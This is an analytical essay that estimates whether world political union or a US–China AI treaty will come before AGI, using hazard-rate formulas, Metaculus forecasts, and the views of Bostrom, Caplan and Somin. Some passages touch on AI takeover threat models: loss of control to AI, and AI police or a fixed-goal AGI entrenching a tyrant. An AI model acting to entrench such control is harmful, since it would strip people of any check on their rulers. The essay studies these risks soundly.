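Union could also speed up a technology by pooling money and expertise. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global satellite communications system, as proof that a multilateral project can build an important technology and bring its members larger benefits than the United States could have achieved alone. Its satellites covered the world by 1969. But ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea agreed in 2006 to build together, is many years behind schedule.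 Pooling probably helps most when the science is well understood and the main obstacle is cost. Companies already spend enormous sums on AI without pooling, so political union seems more likely to delay AGI than to hasten it.

Even the prospect of a union or a treaty can speed up technological development, because governments may rush to finish whatever it would forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests in 1962, the year before their partial test ban, than in any other year. Tension over Berlin and Cuba explains some of the testing, but an AI treaty with a start date announced years in advance would give companies a similar incentive to rush.

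### Writing down separate cases

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had run the RAND study, began working on a method for events that affect each other in 1966. They first used it in a game called *Future*, which they made for an aluminium company. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of the other events. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, gives the rule that keeps such estimates consistent. With U for union and T for the technology, it is:

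P(U) = P(T) × P(U given T) + P(not T) × P(U given not T)

This limits what a forecaster can consistently believe. *Persistent Path-Dependence* quotes Metaculus forecasters as giving AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Suppose someone accepts that figure and, based on the record of empires, gives a world state a 2% chance of forming by the same year. Even if a world state never formed without AGI, its chance given AGI could be no more than 0.02/0.9, or 2.2%. Someone who thinks AGI would have a 20% chance of producing a world state by 2100 must therefore raise the overall estimate to at least 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Gordon considers finding such contradictions one of the main benefits of the exercise.

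Gordon also separates probabilities that experts judge in isolation from those that already allow for other events. A forecaster should adjust an estimate only for the effects it leaves out. A forecaster who expects a treaty should therefore adjust the AI Futures Project's dates, which leave out a deliberate slowdown. Taagepera's curve needs less adjustment because it already includes part of technology's effect.

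The formula doesn't show which event comes first, because "both by 2100" covers either order. The forecaster can keep track of the order by listing separate cases and giving each a weight. The weights below are rough judgements for AGI and a world state.

| Case | What the forecaster assumes | What changes in the calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither event has much effect on the other | Nothing: use the two separate forecasts | 50% |
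| Technology brings union | AGI leads to union through a decisive lead, cheap enforcement or a disaster | The yearly chance of union jumps once AGI arrives | 10% |
| Technology prevents union | AGI leads to lasting fear, very strong defences, a ruinous war or loss of control to AI | The yearly chance of union falls, perhaps to zero, once AGI arrives | 30% |
| Union delays technology | A world state limits AGI or ends the race to build it | The yearly chance of AGI falls once union arrives | 10% |

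Each weight is the chance that the events would affect each other in the way the case describes, not the chance that they will happen. The second case gets only 10% because no lead or disaster has come close to uniting the world. Even so, if AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and union would follow soon afterwards, this case would add about nine percentage points to the chance of a world state by then. In a forecast about a treaty on AI, the fourth case should get much more weight, since the treaty's purpose would be to delay or control AI. Some possible worlds fit more than one case, and the forecaster can assign them to the one with the strongest effect or add a fifth case.

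The forecaster should calculate the chance of union over the whole period in each case before combining the cases. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, the yearly chance of union after AGI is 10%, and in the other it is zero. After 50 years, union is almost certain in the first case and has not happened in the second, so the overall chance of union is about 50%. Averaging the two rates first would give 5% a year, and a 92% chance of union after 50 years (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That is too high because it treats the case as if it were chosen again at random each year, when the same case holds for all 50 years.

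In the second and third cases, the effect begins only after AGI has arrived, so it changes whether union follows but not which comes first. Only earlier effects can change the order, for instance if weaker AI makes inspections cheap or a narrow agreement delays AGI long enough for a higher degree of integration to arrive first.

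## Calculating which is likely to come first

Hardly anyone has directly forecast which event will come first, but many people have forecast one of the two. A short formula can combine a forecast of each event into the probability that integration comes first.

### Existing forecasts

The clearest public forecast of a world state is Metaculus' question *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* In late 2024, 145 people had answered it, and their combined forecast was 6%, with a range from 2% to 16.7%. By autumn 2025, 147 people had answered and the forecast was 7%. That is several times the 1% or 2% that the record of empires supports. AI may explain part of the gap, since a government imposed on everyone by an AGI project would count.

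A government could also meet the 80% threshold without including every major power. China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of its output, so a government of all other countries would qualify even if China stayed independent and kept its nuclear weapons.

Forecasts of a narrow agreement have changed much more. In January 2025, 19 people on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development before 2030, and a 71% chance before 2040. In June 2026, a Metaculus forecast for a US–China AI treaty, with 31 forecasters, was 12% by 2030 and 45% by 2040. The two governments set up their AI dialogue in September, so the probabilities may have risen since June. With so few forecasters, a few people changing their minds can change the probabilities a lot.

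In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists whether governments would keep up with AI. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of RAND's method that looks for disagreements instead of one agreed forecast. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

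In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Only 28% thought it likely that treaties or international bodies would provide robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, although 86% considered this desirable, and 9% expected governments to restrict large AI models severely in the next few years. In the second round, the United Nations came last of five forums when respondents were asked which mattered most for global cooperation.

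The 28% is a share of experts, not a probability. If every expert had put the chance at 40%, presumably none would have called the outcome likely. The panel was also small, with 22 people in the first round, only two of them from industry. Unlike RAND's experts, they did not revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. One respondent rejected the premise that regulation must lag behind technology, because laws such as the AI Act set out values that new technologies have to meet. The survey is decent evidence that specialists in 2024 expected governments to fall behind, but it can't be used to calculate by how much.

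### The formula

Suppose that the technology and integration each have a constant hazard rate and that neither affects the other. Call the rates *h*ₜ for the technology and *h*ᵢ for integration. If a year passes in which neither event happens, the situation is exactly what it was before, so quiet years make no difference to the odds. All that matters is which event ends the wait, and the chance that it is integration equals integration's share of the combined rate:

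P(integration first) = *h*ᵢ / (*h*ₜ + *h*ᵢ)

For example, if integration has a hazard of 1% a year and the technology 3%, integration comes first a quarter of the time. (Both could happen in the same year, but this possibility disappears if we divide time into short enough steps.)

Forecasters more often give medians than hazard rates. At a constant hazard the median wait *m* is about 0.69/*h*, so each *h* can be replaced by 0.69/*m*. The 0.69 cancels:

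P(integration first) = (1/*m*ᵢ) / (1/*m*ₜ + 1/*m*ᵢ) = *m*ₜ / (*m*ₜ + *m*ᵢ)

The technology's median is on top because a slower technology gives integration more time.

A forecast such as "6% by 2100" has to be converted into a median before it can go into the formula. In late 2024, 2100 was 75 years away, and a 6% chance of union leaves a 94% chance of none:

0.94 = 0.5^(75/*m*ᵢ)

*m*ᵢ = 75 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.94 ≈ 840 years

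The newer forecast of 7% gives about 710 years. Both numbers are extrapolations from the forecasts that hold the yearly chance constant for centuries, and no forecaster on Metaculus proposed either one.

### Four worked examples

The inputs below are illustrative. Thirty years is roughly how far off AI researchers in the early 2020s thought human-level AI was, and 200 years is the upper end of Wendt's guess for a world state. Five years is close to Metaculus's median forecast in July 2026, which put the first general AI system in November 2030. The AI Futures Project expects AGI sooner.

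| Median wait for the technology | Median wait for integration | Calculation | Chance that integration comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 200 years (world state) | 30/230 | 13% |
| 5 years | 200 years (world state) | 5/205 | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 840 years (world state) | 5/845 | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 10 years (narrow agreement) | 5/15 | 33% |

If one accepts the forecast of AGI in five years, AGI will almost certainly come before a world state, whichever end of the Metaculus range one uses for the world state. The ends of that range, 2% and 16.7%, correspond to medians of about 2,600 and 280 years, which give a world state a 0.2% or 1.7% chance of coming first.

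The result for a narrow agreement is far more sensitive to the assumed timelines. If the agreement takes 30 years, which is about what the history of arms control suggests, the chance that it comes first falls from 33% to 14%. If the agreement takes ten years, the chance is 50% if AGI also takes ten, and 20% if AGI takes two and a half. The last possibility deserves some weight. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

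### Whether a constant hazard is realistic

A constant hazard is a fair approximation for AGI. It implies a 25% chance that AGI arrives within about 0.4 times the median wait and a 75% chance within twice the median wait. Starting from July 2026 with a median of November 2030, those dates are May 2028 and March 2035. The range on Metaculus ran from March 2028 to October 2036. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as it normally does on the site, the forecast is close to a constant hazard with a slightly longer tail.

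A constant hazard is a poor approximation for a world state. In the example with medians of 5 and 200 years, half of the 2.4% comes from cases in which a world state forms within the next five years. To allow for Wendt's earlier stages, suppose that a world state is impossible for 20 years and has the same constant hazard after that. AGI with a five-year median has a 1 in 16 chance of not arriving within those 20 years, so the chance that a world state comes first falls to 2.4% divided by 16, or 0.15%.

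The June 2026 forecasts for a US–China treaty don't fit a constant hazard either. They imply a hazard of about 4% a year until 2030, 6% from 2030 to 2035, and 3% from 2035 to 2040. The peak comes just after the median date for AGI. This might be noise, since only 31 people gave forecasts, or the forecasters may expect governments to sign a treaty because AGI has arrived. If so, much of the treaty's probability comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives first, and the formula would overestimate the chance that the treaty comes first.

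### Treating the earlier median as certain

On the assumptions above, someone who expects AGI in five years and a treaty in ten should still give the treaty a one-in-three chance of coming first.

Medians also hide the slow cases, which matter a great deal when integration is expected late. Compare two forecasters who both have a five-year median for AGI. One believes in a constant hazard. The other gives an 80% chance that present methods will lead to AGI, with a median of 3.7 years, and a 20% chance that they will stall, with a median of 50. Against a world state in 200 years, the first gets 2.4%. The second gets:

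0.8 × 3.7/203.7 + 0.2 × 50/250 = 0.055

That is more than twice as high, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that AI progress stalls. To better estimate the chance that political union comes first, it is therefore more useful to study how likely a long delay in AGI is than whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2031.

For a technology that may be impossible, the effect is larger still. Take assemblers, with a 40% chance that they can never work, a median of 30 years if they can, and a world state in 200 years. If a world state eventually forms whatever happens, the chance that it comes before assemblers is:

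0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 30/230 = 0.48

Most of this 48% comes from cases in which assemblers never exist, so it is not the chance that the world will unite in time to control them. If assemblers do work, that chance is only 13%.

### Dating one thing and concluding another

*One World Government by 2150*, an online post, makes this mistake on purpose. It plots the record number of voters in a single election over time, finds that the record has doubled about every 30 years, and extends the trend until it reaches the projected world population around 2150. The post presents an election in which every living person votes as a world government, but later concedes that it might not be one. India set the 2024 record of 642 million voters, and that election did not increase its authority over other countries.

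Serious forecasts are open to the same confusion, because questions that sound alike can have very different answers. The table uses Metaculus forecasts from June 2026, though the frontier AI forecast comes from a separate Metaculus page. It converts each forecast into a median wait and compares that wait with AGI arriving in five years.

| Agreement | Forecast | Implied median wait | Chance that it comes before AGI |
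|---|---|---|---|
| An international agency to oversee transformative AI | 47% before 2030 | 4 years | 56% |
| A US–China AI treaty | 45% by 2040 | 16 years | 24% |
| A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development | 9% before 2029 | 19 years | 21% |
| A US–China treaty limiting AGI | 5% before 2030 | 48 years | 9% |

All four could reasonably be called "international control of AI", but the chance that it comes first ranges from 9% to 56% depending on which one is meant. An agency might have no power to stop anyone, while a treaty limiting AGI would require each government to give up something it badly wants. It would be a mistake to treat the 56% as the chance that the great powers will have stopped racing, because it applies to a different definition of control.

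The definition of the technology matters almost as much. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, was September 2027, about three years before the median for general AI. If the median forecast for an agreement is ten years away, the agreement has a 10% chance of coming before weakly general AI and a 30% chance of coming before general AI.

### Ignoring dependence

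The formula assumes that the two events do not affect each other, but its input forecasts usually allow for some effect. The 7% for a world government includes scenarios in which AGI came first and produced that government. If these make up half of the 7%, 3.5% is left for world governments that AGI did not produce. The median wait for such a government is about 1,440 years, and its chance of preceding AGI is 0.3%, half the figure in the table of worked examples.

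One way to deal with this is to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a treaty by 2032 if AGI has not arrived by then. Alexander points out that the answers are easy to misread. People who ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election usually want to know whether a Democratic victory would help or harm it, but a bad economy might be the reason the Democrats won. Similarly, forecasters might expect AGI sooner in worlds with a treaty, even though the treaty itself would slow AI down, because alarming progress in AI would make governments sign one.

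This confusion matters to someone deciding whether to work for a treaty, but not to someone who only wants to know which comes first, because they need to know which events go together and not whether one causes another. They could even skip the formula and ask whether a binding treaty between the United States and China will be in force on the day a company or government first announces AGI. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and anyone can put a question like this to them cheaply. But they did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, so for now their answers could be used to check the calculation but not to replace it.

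### Adding a disaster that speeds up agreement

Dependence can also favour integration. In the example with AGI in five years and a narrow agreement in ten, the chance that the agreement comes first was 33%. If a serious AI accident frightened governments so much that the median wait for an agreement fell from ten years to two, that chance would be 5/7, or 71%, once the accident had happened.

This case needs a weight, and the right one is the chance that the accident comes before both AGI and the agreement. An accident after AGI is too late to change the order, and one after the agreement is not needed. If the accident has a hazard of 5% a year, compared with 13.9% for AGI and 6.9% for the agreement, its share of the total is 5/25.8, or 19.4%. The overall chance is then:

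0.194 × 0.714 + 0.806 × 0.333 = 0.41

So the possibility of a disaster that would make agreement five times as fast raises the chance of reaching an agreement in time from 33% to 41%. The gain is modest mainly because AGI will probably arrive before the disaster.

Two years may also be too fast. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Guest (2023) gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously over a treaty regulating the training of AI models, if extreme risks from AI had alarmed both the public and policymakers and advocates pushed hard for the treaty. Guest thought it would then take about four years to sign, with a 90% range of two to eight. This estimate was based partly on five groups of past agreements, whose average negotiating times ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral treaties since 1945 to 9.4 years for nuclear safeguards agreements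 with richer countries.

With Guest's numbers, there is a 40% chance that the accident cuts the median wait to four years and a 60% chance that it changes nothing:

0.4 × 5/9 + 0.6 × 5/15 = 0.42

0.194 × 0.42 + 0.806 × 0.333 = 0.35

The accident now adds only about two percentage points to the original 33%.

Past disasters support both versions. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed on two conventions within five months. But the IAEA already existed to draft them, and the conventions only obliged states to report accidents and help one another. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty, since it did little harm outside the plant and the United States could fix its own rules. Covid-19 killed millions of people in almost every country, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States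 stayed out of it. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance that if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, the policy response would be insufficient.

A disaster raises the chance that a world state comes before AGI by a larger factor but leaves it low. If the same kind of accident cut the median wait for a world state from 840 years to 50, that chance would rise from 0.6% to about 3%.

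## Judging whether political union before the technology would be safer

A low chance of political union before AGI is bad news only if union would make AGI's arrival safer. People who worry about the order usually assume it would, because a common authority could set a careful pace where rivals would race. But after AGI arrived, that authority would control it in addition to holding political power.

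### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general argument for uniting first is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

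In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb had turned out to need only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Governments could not have kept the simpler method secret for long, since students would have worked it out, and they could not have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, which today would be over 8,000 people, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

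The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

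1. States can't watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit an act that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have varied motives. Many pursue money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

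International anarchy is only the second of these. A world state with ordinary police forces would end international anarchy and still be helpless against 8,000 people with homemade bombs, so political union is not enough to protect against every black ball. Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and they need different remedies:

| Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What would prevent it |
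|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Extremely effective policing everywhere, and a way to compel states that refuse to provide it |
| "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance strong enough to bind those states |
| "Worse global warming" | Millions of people each do a little harm for private gain | Rules that all the large countries enforce |
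| "Surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Better science, or luck |

A race to build AGI is the same kind of problem as the safe first strike. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A union could remove that choice. It would help much less with a hidden flaw, because Bostrom defines that as a case where well-coordinated people would also go ahead. A world government might still do somewhat better than rivals, since it could spend another ten years checking without being overtaken.

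Bostrom finds other remedies weak. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous kinds. Changing people's motives would not help much against easy nukes. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because one such person with a technology that powerful might be enough.

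### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it isn't. He argues that this possibility is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he thinks people already know them. So it is a mistake to cite the paper as a call for a world state.

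The governance he has in mind is also narrower than a world state. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave everything else to individual countries. A single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy this argument, which should worry anyone who likes it because they picture a democratic federation.

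In practice Bostrom would begin with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. He warns that these cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

Bostrom argues against waiting to act until a particular danger is in sight. He notes that both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous discovery in biology might give only hours or days of warning, while a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks it might still be the lesser risk if it kept frightened governments from building a cruder system in a crisis.

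In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By Sandberg's measure, a nuclear bomb and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the bomb also needs a large support team. This is evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose argument requires only one technology that breaks the pattern.

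Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Some unlikely but extreme scenarios can support more government, while others, such as a permanent world tyranny, can support less, and nobody has a good way of weighing them against each other.

### Caplan on how tyrannies end

In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that their regimes were very secure while starving millions of people. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

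Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. A regime can shut its borders, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it.

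The evidence is thin because it consists of a few successions in two countries. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice beside a far richer South Korea, so a freer rival evidently doesn't always undermine a dictatorship, at least within the "few generations" Caplan allows. Rivals can also help a tyrant. Caplan cites George Orwell's idea that hostile states prop one another up, and a reader commenting on Caplan's summary at Econlib (2005) argued that a world dictator would lack the foreign enemy that dictators use as an excuse. Caplan's effect is probably stronger, because a dictator without foreign enemies can find enemies at home, as Stalin did, but his opponents can't compare their country with a prosperous foreign one if none exists.

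Political division alone would not prevent lasting totalitarianism, though. Caplan agrees with Orwell that a world of three totalitarian states could also be very stable, because none of them would make the others look bad.

Caplan also gave numbers. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand at 5%. If the number of countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, it rises to 25%. These figures limit how likely he can think a single world state is:

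0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

So Caplan can put the chance of the number of countries falling to one at no more than 20%. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is less informative than it looks, because a totalitarian world government more or less requires that only one country is left. The 25% could include worlds conquered by a tyrant, which are not evidence about whether a free union would become totalitarian. But Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so his 25% is mostly the chance that a democratic world government later becomes totalitarian.

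Bostrom disputed this in correspondence with Caplan. He suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, since a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications make it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do that. If he is wrong, the alternative to an early union may be a later one imposed by the first AGI project. Bostrom had argued in 2005 that a singleton formed before such a breakthrough could share the benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever made the breakthrough. That is the best argument for integration-first in the case of AI, and it doesn't depend on a black ball existing.

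### Exit, competition and correction from outside

Ilya Somin, a law professor, opposes world government although he dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people have more control over how they are governed when they move than when they vote, because one vote almost never decides an election, while a person who emigrates gets a different government. Nobody could emigrate from a world government, and voters would struggle to judge it because most know little about their own country's policies and would know less about everyone else's.

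Somin also fears that political union would end competition between governments. Governments that compete for businesses and skilled workers have a reason to keep taxes and regulations moderate, and they can copy what works elsewhere. These benefits are real, but competition may also discourage strict AI safety rules, because a country that imposes them may lose companies to one that doesn't. Uniting first is meant to end that kind of competition.

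His most serious worry is despotism. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. But 37% is the chance that it stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the risk is 63%. The correction strengthens his argument, although the 1% is only an illustration.

What makes this risk worse for a world government than for a country is that, as Bostrom notes, a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it, whether by example or by force. The effect of losing these corrections can be large. If *f* is the yearly chance that a free government becomes a dictatorship and *r* is the yearly chance that a dictatorship ends, then in the long run:

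share of time under dictatorship = *f* / (*f* + *r*)

With *f* at 1% and *r* at 2%, people live under dictatorship a third of the time. If the absence of outsiders cuts *r* to 0.1%, the share rises to 91%, even though free government is no more likely to fall than before.

Somin points out that a world government that held all the nuclear weapons could also use them on a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. A world government would also make it easier to establish a lasting totalitarian regime. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a regime must first gain control of a large part of the world, and then eliminate competition, resistance and change. Capturing an existing world government would accomplish the first step at once.

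One contributor to IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* thinks such critics notice the harm that governments do but overlook the harm of having none. He thinks Somalia without a government was worse for the average person than Stalin's Soviet Union. But most people already live under a working state, so a world without a common government is not like Somalia. The question is whether to put another authority above those states.

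In *Is World Government Inevitable?*, Hanson concludes that even if a world government is bound to come, it is probably best not to start one until people can coordinate well enough. He offers little argument for this, but his example of imperial China suggests one. Before the first emperor united the known world in 221 BC, Chinese thinkers already agreed that it should have a single ruler, and that shared ideal helped the empire survive long periods of terrible government. If a world government proved as hard to abandon, its founders would need to get the design right at the start.

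Waiting until people are better at coordinating also has problems. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson recalls imagining that better methods of government could lead to larger alliances or even a world government, so better coordination and political union might arrive together. And if AGI is only a few years away, waiting almost certainly means that AGI comes first.

### Safer forms of union

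Defenders of integration have three main replies to these fears.

One option is to restrain everybody by law without creating a central command. The clearest example is Deudney's scheme, in which several authorities must agree before anyone can use a weapon. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent bodies would have to approve before the system could run, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Somin doubts that legal limits last, noting that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. But none of the three has become a dictatorship. Limits that depend on physical control should also last longer than limits on paper, because a leader who wants to break them needs the help of people who hold the other keys.

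Another reply is that the union could stay diverse. Bostrom points out that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that a good one might deliberately maintain different kinds of society. People could compare these societies and perhaps move between them. Somin accepts that a world government might make moving easier by removing border controls, though he notes that many governments restrict movement inside their own territory. Diversity would help a well-meaning government notice its mistakes, but it would offer little protection from a malicious government, which could abolish it.

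The third option is to control one technology and leave the world otherwise divided. Somin prefers agreements among a few major powers, because each knows that the arrangement would collapse if it cheated. Such an agreement suits advanced AI fairly well while only a few countries can make the chips it needs. Under a narrow agreement, people also still have somewhere to flee to, and each government still has rivals that might embarrass it.

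But narrow agreements have been slow. Somin's examples are the Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019. Narrow agreements also cover only dangers that governments have already recognised, so they wouldn't protect against a black ball that nobody expects. And an agency able to inspect every large data centre in the world might gain wider powers. Somin warns that strong global institutions can grow into a world state in all but name, and that the public is less likely to resist an institution that isn't called a government.

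### How surveillance and AI change the argument

Bostrom describes a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what policing against easy nukes might require. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

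If such tools exist when a union forms, the union could use them to protect people from dangers that no earlier government could have stopped. But they would also make treaties easier to verify, which weakens the case for a union by making treaties a better alternative. Without a union, the tools might make wars between states worse by giving governments more control over their own people. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest of these wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

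On the other side, *Singleton*, an online essay, describes a stable world tyranny backed by mass surveillance as an existential risk. Caplan was less worried about surveillance of the public, because totalitarian regimes had managed to frighten people without it. They were vulnerable to secret doubters among their own leaders, so he worried more about brain scans that could expose doubters, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He thought the risk depended heavily on who controlled the technology. He put the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 3% if genetic screening for personality became cheap and parents could use it as they wished, and at 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

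AI could help a tyrant more than anything on Caplan's list, because dictators have always needed soldiers, police and workers, who can refuse to obey. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an AI police force that reliably suppresses resistance while robots do the work. He adds that such a ruler might have less reason to kill people, since automation would make it cheap to keep them comfortable. An AGI built to enforce fixed goals might also solve the problem of succession, because its copies would keep the same goals, unlike Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who lost faith. AI of this kind would remove most of the internal checks on a tyrant ruling a world union, which would already lack an external check.

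The safety of a union formed before such AI therefore depends partly on how long before it forms. A union formed decades earlier would have time to establish courts, elections and habits of opposition while people could still resist it. One formed only a year earlier would have almost none of that protection.

### When earlier union lowers total risk

The two dangers can go into one rough comparison. Let *v* be the chance that technology devastates a divided world, and *s* the share of that risk that a union would remove. Let *t* be the chance that an early union becomes a lasting tyranny, and *u* the chance that a lasting tyranny arises without one, for instance under the winner of an AI race. If devastation and lasting tyranny are equally bad, and we ignore the chance of suffering both, an early union lowers total risk when:

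*v* × *s* > *t* − *u*

Suppose *v* is 20% and a union would halve it, making the left side 10%. With Caplan's figures of 25% for *t* and 0.1% for *u*, the right side is about 25%, so the union makes things worse. If *u* were 20% because the winner of an AI race might impose a lasting tyranny, the right side would fall to 5%, and the union would make things better. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would be a reason to give the right side more weight.

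Much of the disagreement is about *v*. Caplan wrote in an Econlib post (2008) that nuclear war was the only catastrophe in the book that gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear that AI or nanotechnology threatened his readers more than air travel did. He granted in his chapter that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about tyranny but rate the danger from AI much higher, and so favour the union he opposes.

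Earlier union is most likely to lower total risk if the danger comes from rivalry that no narrower agreement could end, or from individuals whom some states would refuse to police. Union is also safer if members join by consent, no single office controls the weapons and the surveillance, and the union has time to settle before AI can replace soldiers and police. Earlier union mostly replaces one risk with another if a treaty on the technology would have been enough, if frightened governments create the union during an emergency, or if one country imposes it on the rest.

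These conditions are hard to meet before AGI if the current forecasts are right. Europe has spent 75 years on a union that its members can still leave. A world state formed within the next five years would almost have to come from an emergency or from force, the origins most likely to produce the tyranny that Caplan and Somin fear.

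## Deciding what the order implies for urgency

People who agree that AGI will probably arrive before a world state can still disagree about what to do. They could try to speed up diplomacy, slow AI down, or give up on union and make AI as safe as possible among rival states. The choice depends mostly on how long the gap between the two events is and how much people can change it.

### Gubrud's deadline

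Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is the fullest early attempt to derive a deadline from a forecast of the order. He expected states to still be armed rivals when assemblers arrived, and he thought assemblers would make that rivalry far more dangerous, because factories that copy themselves grow exponentially. A mature system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an arms build-up fifteen minutes after its rival would have half as many weapons, and one that started an hour late would have a sixteenth as many.

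Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Every government would feel pressure to start first, and the race would slow only when they ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours. A few hours is too short to negotiate a treaty, so states would have to agree on controls while still at peace.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the copying time. If copying took a month, a country that started a day late would face a rival only about 2% stronger. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. So assemblers would probably exist for some unknown length of time before a late start became fatal.

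It is less clear that an imbalance in weapons would lead to an attack. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until the new technology was very refined, and he noted that a country falling behind could build tens of thousands more warheads. He also doubted that anyone would gain a decisive lead, because getting a few years ahead would cost so much. He thought the race would start because each government feared a rival might gain such a lead.

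His historical comparison is the thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and the Cuban crisis in 1962, when a few accidents or bad decisions could have led to nuclear war. But the superpowers avoided war, and the following year they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. The comparison is good evidence that a fast arms race is dangerous, but weaker evidence for his conclusion that a stable armed peace would be impossible.

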